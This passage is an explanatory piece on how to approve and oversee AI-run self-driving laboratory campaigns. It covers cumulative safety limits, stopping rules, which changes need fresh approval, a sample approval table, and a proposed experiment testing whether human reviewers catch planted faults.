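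If experiment *i* adds an amount *a*ᵢ, a limit on each experiment requires *a*ᵢ ≤ *L*. A limit on the total requires

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *T*.

When *n* is larger than *T*/*L*, a campaign can meet the first limit and still exceed the second. In this example, if the two kinds of well alternate, a total limit of one litre of gas would stop the robot partway through the second plate.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, can include such totals because it applies limits to the state of the whole laboratory, including temperatures, pressures and the materials in each place. Before an action runs, software simulates it and checks whether the laboratory would stay within those limits. This check could prevent the burst bottle if the software tracks the waste and its simulation includes the reaction between the two liquids.

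Even a campaign limit can fail if two campaigns share the bottle, because each could stay within its own limit while their combined total exceeds what the bottle can hold. The limit should therefore apply to the bottle's total across all campaigns.

Knowledge can also accumulate over a campaign, and a running total would not measure it. OpenAI notes that its protein results may have implications for biosecurity. Someone might learn how to make something dangerous from a series of experiments that are each safe, so a reviewer has to consider what the whole campaign could reveal as well as the waste it produces.

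### What a campaign approval should state

The approved aim should include the evidence that would count as success. Robots at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, make and test new materials around the clock. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the laboratory reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in days. Its paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Approving each synthesis in advance wouldn't have settled either question. The team needed to specify, as part of the approval, how it would establish that a material was new.

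The list of materials given to a reviewer should include the containers. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes difficulties in a study of battery solvents at Argonne National Laboratory. One solvent attacked a polystyrene plate almost immediately, while a common battery solvent took days. A reviewer who saw only the list of solvents could have missed the danger to the plate. The equipment was also a hazard, because a misaligned robot once picked up an entire plate when it was supposed to collect liquid.

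Robertson and colleagues also found little published discussion of when an autonomous campaign should end. They stopped theirs when new discoveries had become too rare and expensive to justify the effort, even though they were still finding promising solvents. They compare this to gold prospecting, where stopping is hardest while you still find the occasional nugget. Setting a stopping rule before the first result would make that decision easier. The approval also needs rules for pausing when something goes wrong, and somebody should test them before the campaign starts.

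A clean record is not enough reason to loosen the limits for a very large campaign. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more freedom after it completes a number of operations, typically hundreds, without an incident. After 300 operations without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, a campaign of 29,527 mixtures would have about 295 incidents.

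The hardest part of approving an AI-run campaign may be deciding which changes need fresh approval. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) describes systems that manage a campaign while a person can veto "significant deviations". The approval has to define what counts as significant, or reviewers will apply different standards. Animal-care committees face the same problem when researchers change an approved protocol.

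Giving the software a new tool should count as a significant change. GPT-5 got access to a computer in the fourth round, and the unit-conversion error was in code it wrote, so the new tool probably made a new kind of mistake possible. Lowering a limit or repeating a failed well shouldn't normally need approval, or the reviewer will soon face another long queue. When a change does need approval, the request should show the old and new values side by side and take only a minute or two to submit. Otherwise people will be tempted to edit the record directly, as happened in Toronto.

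This is how an approval might look for a repeat of the protein campaign, with invented figures.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Reduce the cost per gram of three named proteins in 2 mL tubes; confirm the best mixtures with eight repeats |
| Materials | 45 named reagents, the total amount of each, and every type of plate, seal and waste bottle |
| Hazards | The worst credible result in one well, in a full waste bottle and after a robot collision, with a response to each |
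| Limits | 20 microlitres per well, 80 plates per round and six rounds, plus a limit on the contents of each waste bottle |
| Stopping rules | Pause if replicates vary by more than 30% on five plates in a row; end after two rounds that each cut costs by less than 5% |
| Fresh approval | Any new reagent, container, objective or software tool, any higher limit, and any change to the software checks |

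### Faults that nobody counted

Neither team measured how well people detect faults. Smith and colleagues report the two flawed plates they found, but nobody planted known faults or had an independent reviewer search the other 478. Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent could find the best well and whether it interpreted the data correctly, but not whether the researcher who approved the campaign would have noticed a bad method or an unsuitable limit. The two campaigns therefore show that laboratories can work without individual sign-offs, but not whether those sign-offs would have caught more faults.

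A laboratory could test this fairly inexpensively on the simulated instrument in Toronto. It could put flaws into some campaign plans, such as a missing control or a budget too small to answer the question, and other flaws into single requests. One group of scientists would review each request separately, while another would spend the same total time reviewing the whole campaign. The simulator would return recorded data for whatever they approved, so a missed flaw would waste no samples and put nobody at risk. The laboratory could also include the set-up time and hidden faults that the earlier models could only assume.
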